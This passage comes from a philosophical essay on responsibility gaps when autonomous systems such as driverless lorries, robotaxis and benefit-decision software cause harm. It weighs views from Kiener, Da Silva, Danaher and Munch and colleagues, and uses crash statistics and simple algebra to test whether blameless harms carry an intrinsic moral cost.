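Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but doesn't claim to have proved it. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and there was nothing wrong with the driver's judgement. We could then say that a driver who shrugged would simply be callous and would owe the family no special answer. But a pedestrian who saw the accident and shrugged would be callous too, and the family would have no right to an explanation from her of how she had been walking. Kiener's theory explains why they have a claim on the driver in particular.

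The theory implies that many people will have to answer for a harm caused by a driverless vehicle. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol, an engineer, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener accepts that how responsible Carol and Dan each are depends on how much they contributed. But he thinks that a person either is answerable or isn't, so both are answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger obligation to answer than the other. The same goes for any testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

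Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In practice, though, the family can't question hundreds of people, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

Kiener also asks what blame would add if there were a fair and workable way of getting answers. Such a system would show respect to victims and encourage people to take care, and if the answers showed that somebody was at fault, others could still blame her. If nobody was at fault, he sees no need for blame. This directly challenges the intrinsic-cost claim, because it implies that the family can get everything they are owed even if nobody is blameworthy. A defender of the claim can reply that victims want more than answers, but she then has to say what else they want, and the main candidate on the family's list is someone to resent.

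### Taking responsibility at will

Some philosophers think that people can make themselves responsible for a harm by choosing to. David Enoch argues that Williams's driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should take responsibility, much as parents sometimes should for what their children do. Kiener has similarly argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons just by declaring that they are. Promises are similar, since making one creates a new obligation.

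Nobody can make herself blameworthy by declaring that she accepts the blame. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a dilemma that Kiener posed for this idea. If she was not at fault, blame is inappropriate whatever she has declared, and if she was at fault, blame was already appropriate without the declaration. This is a problem for Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her robots do. An engineer can still promise to meet the family, answer their questions and see that they get their money, because she is taking on answerability and perhaps liability, and neither requires fault.

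Kiener's theory of strict answerability is partly a reply to critics who object that responsibility can't come from nothing. If the engineer was answerable from the start, along with hundreds of others, her declaration does not create responsibility. It gives the family permission to turn to her, so they are not picking on her arbitrarily. It would also solve the practical problem by giving them one person to talk to.

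*Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) belongs to the same line of thought, on which people can take responsibility for what such machines do without having been at fault. Susan Wolf offers a reason to do so. She described a virtue that she thought had no name and compared it to generosity. It consists in willingly accepting the consequences of one's actions beyond the part one is to blame for.

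If taking responsibility for a death is a form of generosity, victims cannot demand it, which is awkward for anyone who thinks they are owed it. A family for whom nobody comes forward has then missed a kindness but has not been denied anything it was owed. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility is sometimes obligatory. But then an engineer who could come forward and refuses may be blameworthy for refusing, though not for the death.

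### When someone should fill a gap

Even if people can take responsibility for a blameless harm, it doesn't follow that someone always should. By a responsibility gap Da Silva means a mismatch between how much responsibility the best theories assign and how much seems appropriate. Someone fills the gap if, without being fully responsible, she does what a responsible person would have to do, such as apologising or paying compensation. Da Silva thinks that people should fill a gap only if it meets six conditions:

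1. It arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm.
2. It is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise.
3. Somebody is able to do something about the harm.
4. Doing so would achieve one of the purposes of holding people responsible.
5. There are reasons to call on a particular person to do it.
6. There is no other acceptable way of achieving that purpose.

Da Silva illustrates the first condition with a program that sets film rental prices and occasionally charges a dollar too much. Arranging refunds and apologies would cost more than the harm. Examples of scapegoating help to explain the fifth condition. In one, several teams build parts of an AI tool, and the licence requires them to name someone who will bear responsibility for its errors. A team picked by lottery has to choose the person, and its members vote for their least popular colleague, who did little more than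 assist. Naming him satisfies the licence, but he is no more responsible for the errors than anyone else.

The lorry case meets the first three conditions if there were good reasons to use driverless lorries, since the harm is a death and the firm can still do something for the family. Whether it meets the rest depends on what the family still needs. If they need only money, an insurer can pay, and the sixth condition implies that nobody should take responsibility just for that. If they want to hear from someone who helped build the lorry, an insurer can't provide that. The chief engineer might be a reasonable person to ask, because she knows how the software works and had some authority over it.

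Da Silva also considers the idea that we should fill gaps simply so that every wrong has someone to blame. He calls this an aesthetic reason, and thinks it perverse to burden people with responsibility they don't have for the sake of a tidier moral picture. A defender of the intrinsic-cost claim can accept this argument, since it only opposes one remedy, and say that the lack of anyone to blame is bad but can't be remedied. Da Silva's own view is that gaps as such can be morally neutral, and that the unmet need for something like an apology or compensation is what calls for a response. If someone meets those needs, it is hard to say what the family would still be missing.

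### Bad luck and being slighted

Strawson's account of resentment suggests an objection to the victim-centred defence. Resentment is a response to ill will or a lack of good will. If there was neither, the victim was unlucky but not slighted, so he has no claim to have anyone blamed.

Resentment can be a reasonable response to a fault other than ill will, as one of Tannenbaum's examples shows. A nurse cares about his patients but is overconfident about his memory, so he doesn't write down the doctor's instructions. He gives a patient the wrong dose and she has a seizure. There was nothing wrong with his will, but he is blameworthy, and she may reasonably resent what he did. Resentment still requires a fault, though, and the people who made the lorry had none.

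A better reply is that someone chose to expose the pedestrian to the lorry, so he was not unlucky in the way that someone struck by lightning is. In another of Tannenbaum's cases, taken from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman turns on the light at home, and a freak electrical fault kills her neighbour. She had no reason to suspect that the switch was dangerous. The haulage firm, by contrast, knew that lorries like this one would sometimes kill people, and it sent them out anyway, for profit, on roads that the pedestrian had to cross.

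The reply is right about that, but what follows depends on whether the firm's choice was fair. If the firm took an unacceptable risk, or made pedestrians bear a danger from which only other people benefited, it wronged them. The death was then not blameless, and the family may resent the people who made the decision. If the risk was acceptable, perhaps because these lorries kill fewer people than the ones they replaced, the firm still owes the family an explanation of why it thought the risk worth taking. It should probably also pay for the damage, since it made money from the activity. But the family have no more reason to resent it than they would have to resent a careful firm with human drivers, which also knows that its lorries will sometimes kill people.

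The firm can still slight them afterwards. If it describes the death as bad luck, refuses to meet them and leaves everything to its lawyers, they will have good reason to resent it, and it will clearly be to blame for how it treated them.

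## Reasons to welcome the absence of anyone blameworthy

If the lorry's engineers had been careless, the pedestrian would still have died, and somebody would have had to live with having carelessly killed him. So even if a blameless harm leaves the victim's family without someone to resent, it may spare other people something bad. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that machines could relieve people of some painful decisions if society accepted that nobody was responsible for the results. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even if she never suffers for it. If they are right, the absence of anyone blameworthy for a harm is, in one respect, good in itself.

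### Choices that leave a loss either way

Danaher calls a choice tragic when a person's obligations or values conflict and she has to sacrifice one of them whatever she does. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one, though normally she has a duty to save both. Danaher thinks that whichever patient she saves, her obligation to the other leaves a "moral remainder", which she may feel as regret.

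Some philosophers deny that there are such choices. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both. Another is that she should save the patient who stands to gain more years of healthy life, and that this duty overrides the other. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, his first belief disappears. If he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still want to go to New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like the conflict between these two desires.

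Danaher adds that values such as freedom and equality have no common scale, and that each person is unique, so saving one patient can't make up for losing the other. He accepts that both claims are controversial, but thinks people's uncertainty about them may be enough, because the doctor will then keep wondering whether she chose rightly.

He describes three ways of coping. In "illusionism", people persuade themselves that there was no conflict, like those who worry about the climate but take international flights. This spares them distress and lets them get on with things, but it depends on ignoring the truth. In "responsibilisation", they make the choice and live with it. This develops their moral judgement, but other people may punish them for choosing wrongly in a dilemma that had no right answer. In delegation, they pass the choice to someone else, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator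 to divide a field. The arbitrator may be better able to bear the burden, but may also suffer from it, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to judge for themselves. *Beyond Moral Regret*, an article in *Voices in Bioethics*, similarly finds that denying regret, delegating accountability and taking total responsibility are each inadequate alone.

### Delegating to a machine

Danaher thinks delegating a dilemma to a machine does less harm than delegating it to a person, because the machine can settle it without distress. People get this benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap, meaning that the machine can't be responsible and nobody should trace the outcome back to the people who chose to use it. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable machines that take the competing values into account. He also thinks people should keep enough hard decisions for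 themselves to stay good at making them.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't reduce responsibility. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing the budget themselves, they are still responsible when they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the decision that follows is not. For example, farmers who ask an arbitrator to set a boundary choose the arbitrator but not the boundary. Danaher also argues that nobody should be held responsible for a tragic choice, since it is unfair to blame someone for a dilemma she couldn't resolve.

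This second reply weakens the case for machines. If the doctor who saves one patient after careful thought is not blameworthy, there is no blameworthiness for a machine to remove, and her colleagues can refrain from blaming her without one. The machine could still spare her guilt and regret, which is a real benefit, but consequentialists already count effects of that kind. A defender of the intrinsic-cost claim can accept that having no accountable decision-maker sometimes has good effects.

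Danaher's example of people who suffer from other people's delegation is the moderators who review offensive and traumatising posts for Facebook. In a review of his paper for the online law journal Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof suggests that similar arguments apply to drone operators and to people who check footage from police cameras. But much of the moderators' distress comes from having to look at the material. Software that did this for them would spare them that distress even if a named manager had to answer for every deletion, so the benefit doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. Crootof admires the paper but expects to keep arguing for closing such gaps.

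Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Debate about a program that some American states used to predict reoffending showed that no system can meet every attractive standard of fairness at once, so programmers have to choose between them explicitly. Danaher answers that engineers can also build systems that don't reveal how they weigh the competing considerations, and that this is sometimes an advantage. But the relief this offers seems to have serious drawbacks. The system would still sacrifice one value to another without anyone having to face it, which resembles illusionism. The family of a patient who lost out also couldn't get an explanation, which they may be entitled to even if nobody was at fault.

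### Why wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer

Munch and colleagues want a reason to welcome responsibility gaps that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. They build on an argument from *Distributing Responsibility* (2020) by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who imagines two similar seven-year-old boys, Billy and Bobby, joining a class with two free seats. Whoever sits next to Jack will come under his influence and, at 20, commit a serious assault on a man called Jeff. The other boy will do nothing seriously wrong. Jeff suffers the same assault either way, so the seating matters only for the boys' sake.

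Tadros gives three reasons why it matters to an attacker whether he is blameworthy. A blameworthy attacker will probably face punishment and criticism. It will be fitting for others to resent him and for him to feel guilty, whether or not anyone does. And he will have done a serious wrong, which Tadros thinks is bad for him in itself.

To isolate the last reason, Tadros supposes that the boys were too drunk to remember the assault, though not too drunk to be responsible for it. In his example, misleading evidence leads a court to give the innocent one a fairly mild punishment. Tadros says that as Billy's parent he would rather Billy were innocent and punished than guilty and free. He also imagines waking from a coma, knowing only that he was involved in a serious assault, and says he would much prefer to have been the victim, as long as the consequences weren't awful. Most people he has asked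 at seminars and lectures agree with him about both cases, though he admits this is an unscientific survey.

Munch and colleagues use a similar case. A parent hears that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital with equally bad injuries. One attacked the other, who was only defending herself. The parent has reason to hope that Anna didn't start the fight. Munch and colleagues think she should still hope this if the security footage is useless, neither woman remembers anything and nobody will ever find out who started it, and even if both of them died. Since Anna would then face no punishment or guilt, they conclude that being responsible for wrongdoing can in itself make a person's life go worse.

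Somebody is always to blame in this case, so it doesn't directly compare a wrong with a blameless harm. But suppose a sign fell off a building and injured them both, although its owner had maintained it properly. Anna's parent and Dora's parent could both hope that this was what happened. On the broad version of the intrinsic-cost claim, there is a cost whenever no one is blameworthy, so the accident would be worse in one respect than the attack. A defender could say that the benefit to the attacker outweighs this cost, but it is hard to see what the cost is. The example doesn't count against the narrow version, which requires only an accountable decision-maker, because nobody decided that the sign should fall.

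### The benefits office

In Munch and colleagues' main example, a government passes a law that entitles people of modest means to financial help. The government can let either officials or an AI system decide who qualifies. The two are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of error, so either way some people won't get money they are entitled to.

Munch and colleagues argue that there is a pro tanto reason to choose the AI system, even though choosing the officials would mean that someone is responsible when things go wrong. Some applicants lose the same money either way, but if officials decide, some officials also become responsible for wrongdoing. The argument assumes that responsibility gaps exist and that the government doesn't become responsible for every error just by choosing the system. But Munch and colleagues add that if the errors are blameless harms, as some critics of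 responsibility gaps believe, their argument gives a reason to prefer blameless harms. They accept that it may still be best, on balance, to avoid gaps.

Munch and colleagues use another case to show how they differ from Danaher. Smith and Jones screen job applications, and both reject black applicants because of their race. Smith enjoys it, while Jones does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels guilt, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to relieve them. Munch and colleagues think replacing them with a machine would still be good for them, because their wrongdoing makes their lives worse whether they realise it or not. This is plausible, though replacing them would leave both men as racist as before.

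The benefits-office argument is too quick to infer wrongdoing from errors. An official who takes care but misreads a confusing form has an excuse. If officials reject 100 eligible people a year, 20 of them through carelessness or prejudice, the AI system would keep the officials from committing 20 wrongs, not 100.

Munch and colleagues blur this distinction in their reply to retributivists, who might say that wrongdoers deserve whatever they suffer. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing can be worse for someone than she deserves, and give the example of an official who has misleading information through no fault of her own. But this official isn't blameworthy, so a machine couldn't save her from being blameworthy. She may feel terrible about the mistake, as Williams's lorry driver does about the child, but that is the kind of reason Danaher gives.

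### Credit for good decisions

If being responsible for a wrong makes a life go worse, being responsible for something good may make it go better, as Tadros agrees. In another version of the classroom story, Jack is a good influence, and whoever sits next to him will one day save someone's life by doing more than duty requires. Billy's parents then have reason to hope that Billy sits there, even if Bobby would save that person in his place. So machines that take over decisions may deprive people of valuable responsibility for good acts as well as sparing them responsibility for wrongs.

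Munch and colleagues give two answers to this objection. The first is that doing wrong may count for more than doing right. Suppose each correct decision is worth +10 and each wrong one −10. Someone who handles two job applications correctly scores 20. Someone who handles three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice also scores 20, yet it is natural to prefer being the first person. This example supports their answer less than it seems to, because people may prefer the first case for the sake of the fourth applicant, and because a racist rejection is much worse than most office errors.

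Their second answer keeps the values equal but supposes that the officials are right only four times in ten. Each decision then scores an average of (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2. With a machine the score is 0 because nobody is responsible, so it would be better if these officials did not decide.

By the same calculation, officials score higher than the machine if they are right more than half the time. If they are right 95 times in 100, their average is +9. The machine would score higher only if a wrong decision counted more than 19 times as much as a right one. If only one wrong decision in five is blameworthy, a blameworthy one would have to count more than 95 times as much as a right one.

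That is less absurd than it sounds, because routine decisions may earn very little credit. Tadros's example was a life-saving act, whereas few people would admire an official for approving a valid claim. But a surgeon's difficult operation or a judge's wise ruling is a real achievement. The argument is therefore most convincing for dull work that people often do badly, and least convincing for skilled work that they usually do well.

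### Sparing people for their own good

Munch and colleagues also consider the objection that their argument is paternalistic. If a health service replaced all its doctors with AI systems to save them from wrongdoing, the doctors could complain that they would rather keep their jobs and take the risk. Munch and colleagues reply that the objection concerns what we may do to people, and doesn't show that their wrongdoing isn't bad for them. If a hospital adopted AI because it was faster and more accurate, having fewer doctors responsible for wrongdoing would be a further advantage. They grant that many people find meaning in difficult decisions, and that a doctor could rightly feel insulted if someone took those decisions away to save her from error.

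Tadros also discusses paternalism, arguing that there is no liberal objection to preventing someone from doing a serious wrong, because it isn't valuable for her to decide for herself to do it. This argument doesn't help much in the benefits office case, because Tadros's teacher influences how the boys will later use their judgement, whereas the government takes away the officials' judgement altogether, including the good decisions they would have made. It is safer to treat the officials' freedom from fault as a welcome side effect of a change the government has other reasons to make.

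### Removing the decision or making it well

Tadros suggests that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer because it conflicts with what gives her a special moral status. People have this status partly because they can reflect on reasons and act on them, and someone who does wrong uses this ability badly. If this is right, the obvious remedy is to use the ability well. An official who never decides anything avoids misusing her judgement only by not using it. Most of Tadros's real examples, such as education, rehabilitation and support for people leaving the army, help people to choose better and leave the choice to them.

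Sometimes it is better to remove the option to do wrong. Taking a drunk man's car keys is good for him as well as for other road users. It would still be good for him if, by coincidence, another driver hit the pedestrian he would have hit. Munch and colleagues have something like this in mind when they say that the option to do wrong should be removed if we expect people to fail.

A government that gives its officials too many cases and poor records may be setting them up to fail in this way. But it could hire more officials and improve the records, which would help the applicants too. The example leaves out this option because it fixes the number of errors in advance. Anna's parent would rather Anna had stayed at home than attacked Dora. The parent might be happier still to learn that Anna was there and tried to stop a fight.

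None of this implies that a life goes better with fewer chances to be at fault. If it did, people would have a reason to avoid having children or practising medicine, since both bring duties they might neglect. A surgeon who performs thousands of good operations and makes three careless mistakes has been at fault more often than if she had never worked, but few of us would think her career had made her life worse. Munch and colleagues can agree, since they claim only a pro tanto reason, but that reason counts more against doing wrong than against having decisions to make.

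Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that giving up decisions can be bad for the person who gives them up. When judges, doctors or citizens, who already have duties to the people affected, hand a life-altering decision to an AI system, they weaken their own capacities and stop taking responsibility for their society, which Susienka considers a loss of dignity. The person affected also loses the respect shown when someone who understands what is at stake for her makes the decision and tells her about it. Susienka thinks both losses remain even if the system's decision is correct.

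This may be true of a judge who passes a life sentence, but it is less convincing for officials who have three minutes for each form and so hardly have time to think about what is at stake for anybody. Still, it gives the officials an interest that Munch and colleagues need to weigh against the benefit of avoiding fault. It supports keeping an accountable decision-maker, but not the broader idea that someone should be to blame for every harm.

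### The wrongdoer's interest and the victim's

Tadros thinks that if the teacher knew how the boys would turn out and had one art gallery ticket, which both would value equally, she should leave it on the seat next to Jack to make up for his bad luck in becoming an attacker. He concludes that distributive justice favours giving more resources to wrongdoers, other things being equal, though he admits that this is strongly counterintuitive.

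But other things are often not equal. Tadros notes that rewarding wrongdoers would encourage wrongdoing. He also thinks that if Billy assaults Jeff, Billy may have a stronger duty than Bobby to help Jeff, even though helping would make Billy worse off in a second way. So the wrongdoer's misfortune doesn't cancel what he owes the victim.

The same should hold in the benefits office. An applicant who is wrongly refused may be unable to pay her rent. She needs a quick appeal, the missing money and an explanation. If she were more likely to get these from officials, it would be wrong to choose the AI system so that no official would be at fault. She could fairly say that the officials should accept the risk of being at fault, since helping her is their job.

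If she would get all three just as easily with the AI system, she has much less to complain about. She may even prefer its mistake to an official's. An official who rejects her out of prejudice treats her as worth less than other applicants, and a careless one may do so too. If the people who built and chose the system took proper care, she loses the same money without that insult. A defender of the broad version would have to say that the error is worse in one respect because nobody is blameworthy, even though both the applicant and the officials have reason to be glad that nobody is.

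## Testing the claim with equal outcomes and with better ones

If a harm is worse in one respect because nobody is blameworthy for it, we should be able to see the difference by comparing it with an otherwise identical harm for which someone is blameworthy. The size of the difference also matters, because a firm that replaces people with machines usually changes both how many people get hurt and whether anyone is to blame, and has to weigh one against the other.

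### Four deaths

Four people of the same age die instantly under falling concrete. Alice's business rival pushed the block off a roof to kill her. Ben died because a crane operator was looking at his phone. An earthquake shook the block loose above Chloe. David died because the software running a crane misjudged a gust of wind, although its makers and the building firm had all taken due care.

All four lost the same thing, and we can suppose their families grieve equally. Yet most people would say Alice's murder was the worst. On the broad version of the intrinsic-cost claim, Chloe's and David's deaths have a moral cost that the murder doesn't, because nobody is blameworthy for them. A defender of the claim can still agree that the murder was worst if she thinks the rival's wrong adds more badness than the absence of blame does. But if having a culprit made a death better in any respect,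 we might expect to feel, at least faintly, that Alice's death was less bad than Chloe's in that respect, and it is hard to find any such feeling.

Ben's death is a closer test, because carelessness is a much smaller wrong than murder. If having no one to blame is worse than the operator's carelessness, Chloe's death was worse than Ben's. Her relatives would then have some reason to wish that a careless operator had killed her instead.

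Psychologists have tested part of this ranking. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found that people saw intended harms as worse than identical unintended ones, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. *A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment* (Moyer, 2016) reports an experiment in which the damage came to $2,862. People who believed it was accidental estimated it at $2,753 on average, while people who believed it was deliberate estimated it at $5,120. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones in the same range. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the others did but intentional harms about the same, so the gap between their ratings was wider.

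These results fit the ranking of the four deaths, but they also give us a reason to be careful with it. The people who put the damage at $5,120 were wrong, and part of the feeling that Alice's death was the worst may come from a similar mistake about how much she lost. Her murder is still worse once we correct the mistake, because it includes a wrong as well as a death. Both experiments compared intended harms with accidents, not careless harms with blameless ones. Still, people's judgements moved in the opposite direction from what the broad version would lead us to expect.

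According to Moyer, Ames worries that governments may overestimate the damage done by terrorists and so neglect other dangers such as global warming. A government that thought a harm was worse when no one was to blame for it than when it was a crime would make the opposite mistake, by spending more on preventing ten deaths in storms than on preventing ten murders.

A defender of the narrow version can avoid these problems because she holds that only David's death carries the extra cost. She can agree that the murder was worst and that Chloe's case involves no loss beyond her death.

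She still has to show that David's death was worse than Chloe's. Many people may feel that it was, but other differences between the cases could explain that feeling. Somebody chose to put the crane above a street, probably for profit. Other cranes with the same software are still running. It is also natural to suspect that someone cut corners, even after an inquiry has found that nobody did. To remove these differences, suppose that Emma dies under a crane whose careful human operator misjudged the same gust. Somebody put that crane above a street for profit too, and operators elsewhere will make the same mistake. On the narrow version, David's death was worse than Emma's because her operator would have been blameworthy had he been careless. But he wasn't careless, and it is difficult to see how it helps Emma that he could have been blameworthy.

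Some research suggests that people distinguish such cases. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports experiments in which people judged humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, and so judged machines more harshly for accidents. Other findings are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated half of a driving team less when it and the human driver both erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. All these studies concern how harshly people judge the machine, and someone might judge the software harshly without thinking David's death worse than Emma's. Kneer and Christen came closer to testing whether people think the harm itself is worse. Their participants rated how wrong a bombing was, and the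 machine's involvement made little difference to their answers.

### Adding up the harms

Let *D* be how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it, *g* the added badness when no one is blameworthy, and *w* the added badness of a culpable wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities, but we can use arithmetic to work out what a defender of the intrinsic-cost claim has to believe about them.

Suppose a fleet of lorries with human drivers injures 100 people a year. Twenty of the injuries are somebody's fault, and the other 80 happen despite due care. On the broad version, the total badness is 100*D* + 80*g* + 20*w*.

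If driverless lorries would also injure 100 people, all blamelessly, the total is 100*D* + 100*g*. The harms cancel out, leaving 20 extra cases of *g* for the driverless fleet against 20 cases of *w* for the human drivers. The driverless fleet is therefore worse only if *g* is greater than *w*, meaning that an injury is worse when it is nobody's fault than when it is somebody's. This is the same comparison as the one between Chloe and Ben, so anyone who thinks Ben's death was at least as bad as Chloe's should not object, on these grounds, to a machine that does as much harm as people do.

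If the driverless lorries injure 90 people, the total is 90*D* + 90*g*. They cause ten fewer injuries and 20 fewer wrongs than the human drivers, but ten more blameless harms. They are worse only if 10*g* is greater than 10*D* + 20*w*, which means *g* must be greater than *D* + 2*w*. In other words, having no one to blame for an injury would have to be worse than the injury and two wrongs combined.

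At 80 injuries or fewer, no value of *g* makes the driverless fleet worse. A fleet that injures 60 people, for example, causes 40 fewer injuries, 20 fewer wrongs and 20 fewer blameless harms. The worse someone thinks blameless harm is, the more reason they have to prefer the fleet that injures 60.

On the narrow version, the total for the human drivers changes to 100*D* + 20*w*. None of the harms they cause carries *g*, because even a careful driver who injures someone was an accountable decision-maker. Every injury by a driverless lorry does carry *g*. The table gives the point at which the driverless fleet becomes the worse choice on each version.

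| Injuries by driverless lorries, per 100 by human drivers | Broad version: driverless is worse only if | Narrow version: driverless is worse only if |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | *g* > *w* | *g* > *w*/5 |
| 90 | *g* > *D* + 2*w* | *g* > *D*/9 + 2*w*/9 |
| 60 | never | *g* > 2*D*/3 + *w*/3 |

The narrow version has much more force when outcomes are equal. Suppose a culpable wrong is three times as bad as the lack of an accountable decision-maker, so that *w* = 3*g*. The human drivers' 20 wrongs then count for 60*g*, while the driverless fleet's 100 injuries count for 100*g*. So a defender can think murder and carelessness are worse than the lack of an accountable decision-maker and still prefer human drivers when the machines are no safer.

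The two versions give different results because they treat the 80 careful accidents differently. On the broad version, these accidents already carry the moral cost, so a machine that prevents some of them reduces both the injuries and that cost. On the narrow version, they carry no such cost, so every injury a machine causes adds one. This added cost shrinks as the machine gets safer but never becomes an advantage. With 60 injuries, the driverless fleet is worse only if *g* is greater than two thirds of *D* plus one third of *w*.

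How demanding that is depends on the harm. If *D* is a death, someone who objects to the driverless fleet must believe that the lack of an accountable decision-maker is at least two thirds as bad as the death. If *D* is a wrongly refused refund of £20, *g* need not be large to exceed two thirds of it, and a customer might well care more about having a person who can answer for the decision than about the money. So if *g* is roughly the same size for every harm, it could decide trivial cases but hardly matter in grave ones. A defender might reply that *g* grows with the harm. If it is always a tenth of *D*, then, leaving *w* aside, the driverless fleet is worse only if it causes more than about 91 injuries for every 100 caused by human drivers. If *g* is half of *D*, the limit is about 67.

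The calculation also assumes that all the machine's harms are blameless, which is unlikely. If careless testing caused 15 of the 60 injuries, somebody would be blameworthy for those, and *g* would apply only to the other 45. On the narrow version, *g* would then have to exceed about 0.9*D* for the driverless fleet to be worse, again leaving *w* aside. If the manager who put the lorries on the road counts as the accountable decision-maker, *g* no longer applies on the narrow version, and the driverless fleet is better whenever it hurts fewer people.

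### Driverless taxis

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published in Fortune, Sataua (2026) reports that over more than 270 million miles, Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. That is 18 crashes with the taxis for every 100 with human drivers. Leaving *w* aside, the taxis come out worse on the narrow version only if 18*D* + 18*g* is greater than 100*D*, so *g* would have to exceed about 4.6*D*. Someone who prefers human drivers for this reason must think that the lack of an accountable decision-maker in one crash is worse than more than four additional crashes in which people get hurt.

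The underlying numbers come from Waymo, which reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its taxis and 3.77 for human drivers, adjusted for the areas where the taxis drive most. That makes 841 fewer crashes. The gap is proportionally larger for crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo reports 7 of these, where human drivers would have had about 93, and this puts the threshold above 12*D*. On the broad version, a large enough *g* could make the taxis the worse choice only if fewer than 18 of every 100 human injury crashes are nobody's fault.

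Even 4.6*D* is probably too low, because Waymo counts every crash that involved its taxis, whoever caused it. In *Rise of the machines* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They found 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In 28 of these the Waymo car was standing still, and in 13 another vehicle ran into the back of it. They judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in five more. When a human driver hits a stationary taxi, that driver is an accountable decision-maker. If *g* applies to only 10 crashes in 64, it applies to about 3 of the 18, and the threshold rises to roughly 29*D*. This estimate is very rough because it combines a sample of reportable crashes with a later count of injury crashes.

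Some of the remaining crashes may be somebody's fault in the ordinary way. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. In the one that was most clearly the company's fault, a wheel came off, which has nothing to do with autonomous software. An investigator would ask who had serviced the car.

There are also reasons to think the true threshold is lower. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they show how people do drive, not how well they could. The taxis' advantage would be smaller against a fleet of sober, attentive professionals. (Many of the human crashes were therefore culpable, so leaving *w* aside favors the human drivers.) Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which put fewer people at risk, but empty journeys also add to the traffic. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom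 Sataua interviewed, warns that the software and vehicles keep changing, so past mileage may be a poor guide to the present fleet. The comparison also covers only surface streets. In November 2026 California barred the taxis from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

None of these doubts comes close to saving the objection. Using their own method, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, although they relied on Waymo for its mileage. They found 68% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds, and even with that smaller reduction, *g* would have to be about 2.1*D* for the objection to succeed. If the real reduction in injury crashes were only half of what Waymo found, *g* would still have to be about 0.7*D*.

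### Costs and constraints

Some people will object that if everyone has a right to an accountable decision-maker, it may be wrong to deny them one whatever the outcomes. A surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs must not do it. Most people who believe this think that killing the visitor is ruled out from the start, not that his death is more than five times as bad as a patient's. Nozick called such limits "side constraints" and contrasted them with goals that people should achieve as far as possible.

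As a machine gets safer, *g* applies to fewer harms and is easier to outweigh. If the driverless fleet injured only one person a year, *g* would have to be more than 99 times *D* for the fleet to be the worse choice. An accountability constraint would be as strict against that fleet as against one that injured 90 people. It would presumably also apply to a fleet that injured nobody, since the lorries would still be making decisions for which no one was accountable. The constraint is therefore different from the intrinsic-cost claim, which is about harms, although it may be what some defenders of that claim have in mind. Sparrow's view that nobody can fight a just war unless someone is responsible for the deaths is a constraint of this kind.

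As a general rule, the constraint is too strict. When a car crashes, a sensor and a few lines of code determine whether the airbag inflates, and nobody decides at that moment. Early airbags killed some people, including children, who would have survived without them. Regulators had good reason to make airbags safer, but no good reason to ban them just because no person had decided to inflate them.

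A defender could limit the constraint to decisions that single out a particular person for harm. The surgeon's case fits this limit, because he would have to choose the visitor and kill him on purpose. A prison sentence fits too, and Susienka's argument about dignity explains why a prisoner might object to being sentenced by software. But the limited constraint doesn't cover the driverless lorry, which wasn't aimed at anyone and, like every vehicle, exposed everybody on the road to a small risk.

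Many philosophers think that constraints give way when enough is at stake, so that it might be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million. An accountability constraint like this would permit the driverless fleet once it prevented enough injuries. Its defenders would have to say how many is enough, and any number may look arbitrary, but that is a familiar problem for constraints in general. The accountability constraint also has a more specific problem if Königs is right that a show of respect matters less than a single life, because the threshold is then so low that the constraint hardly differs from a small moral cost.

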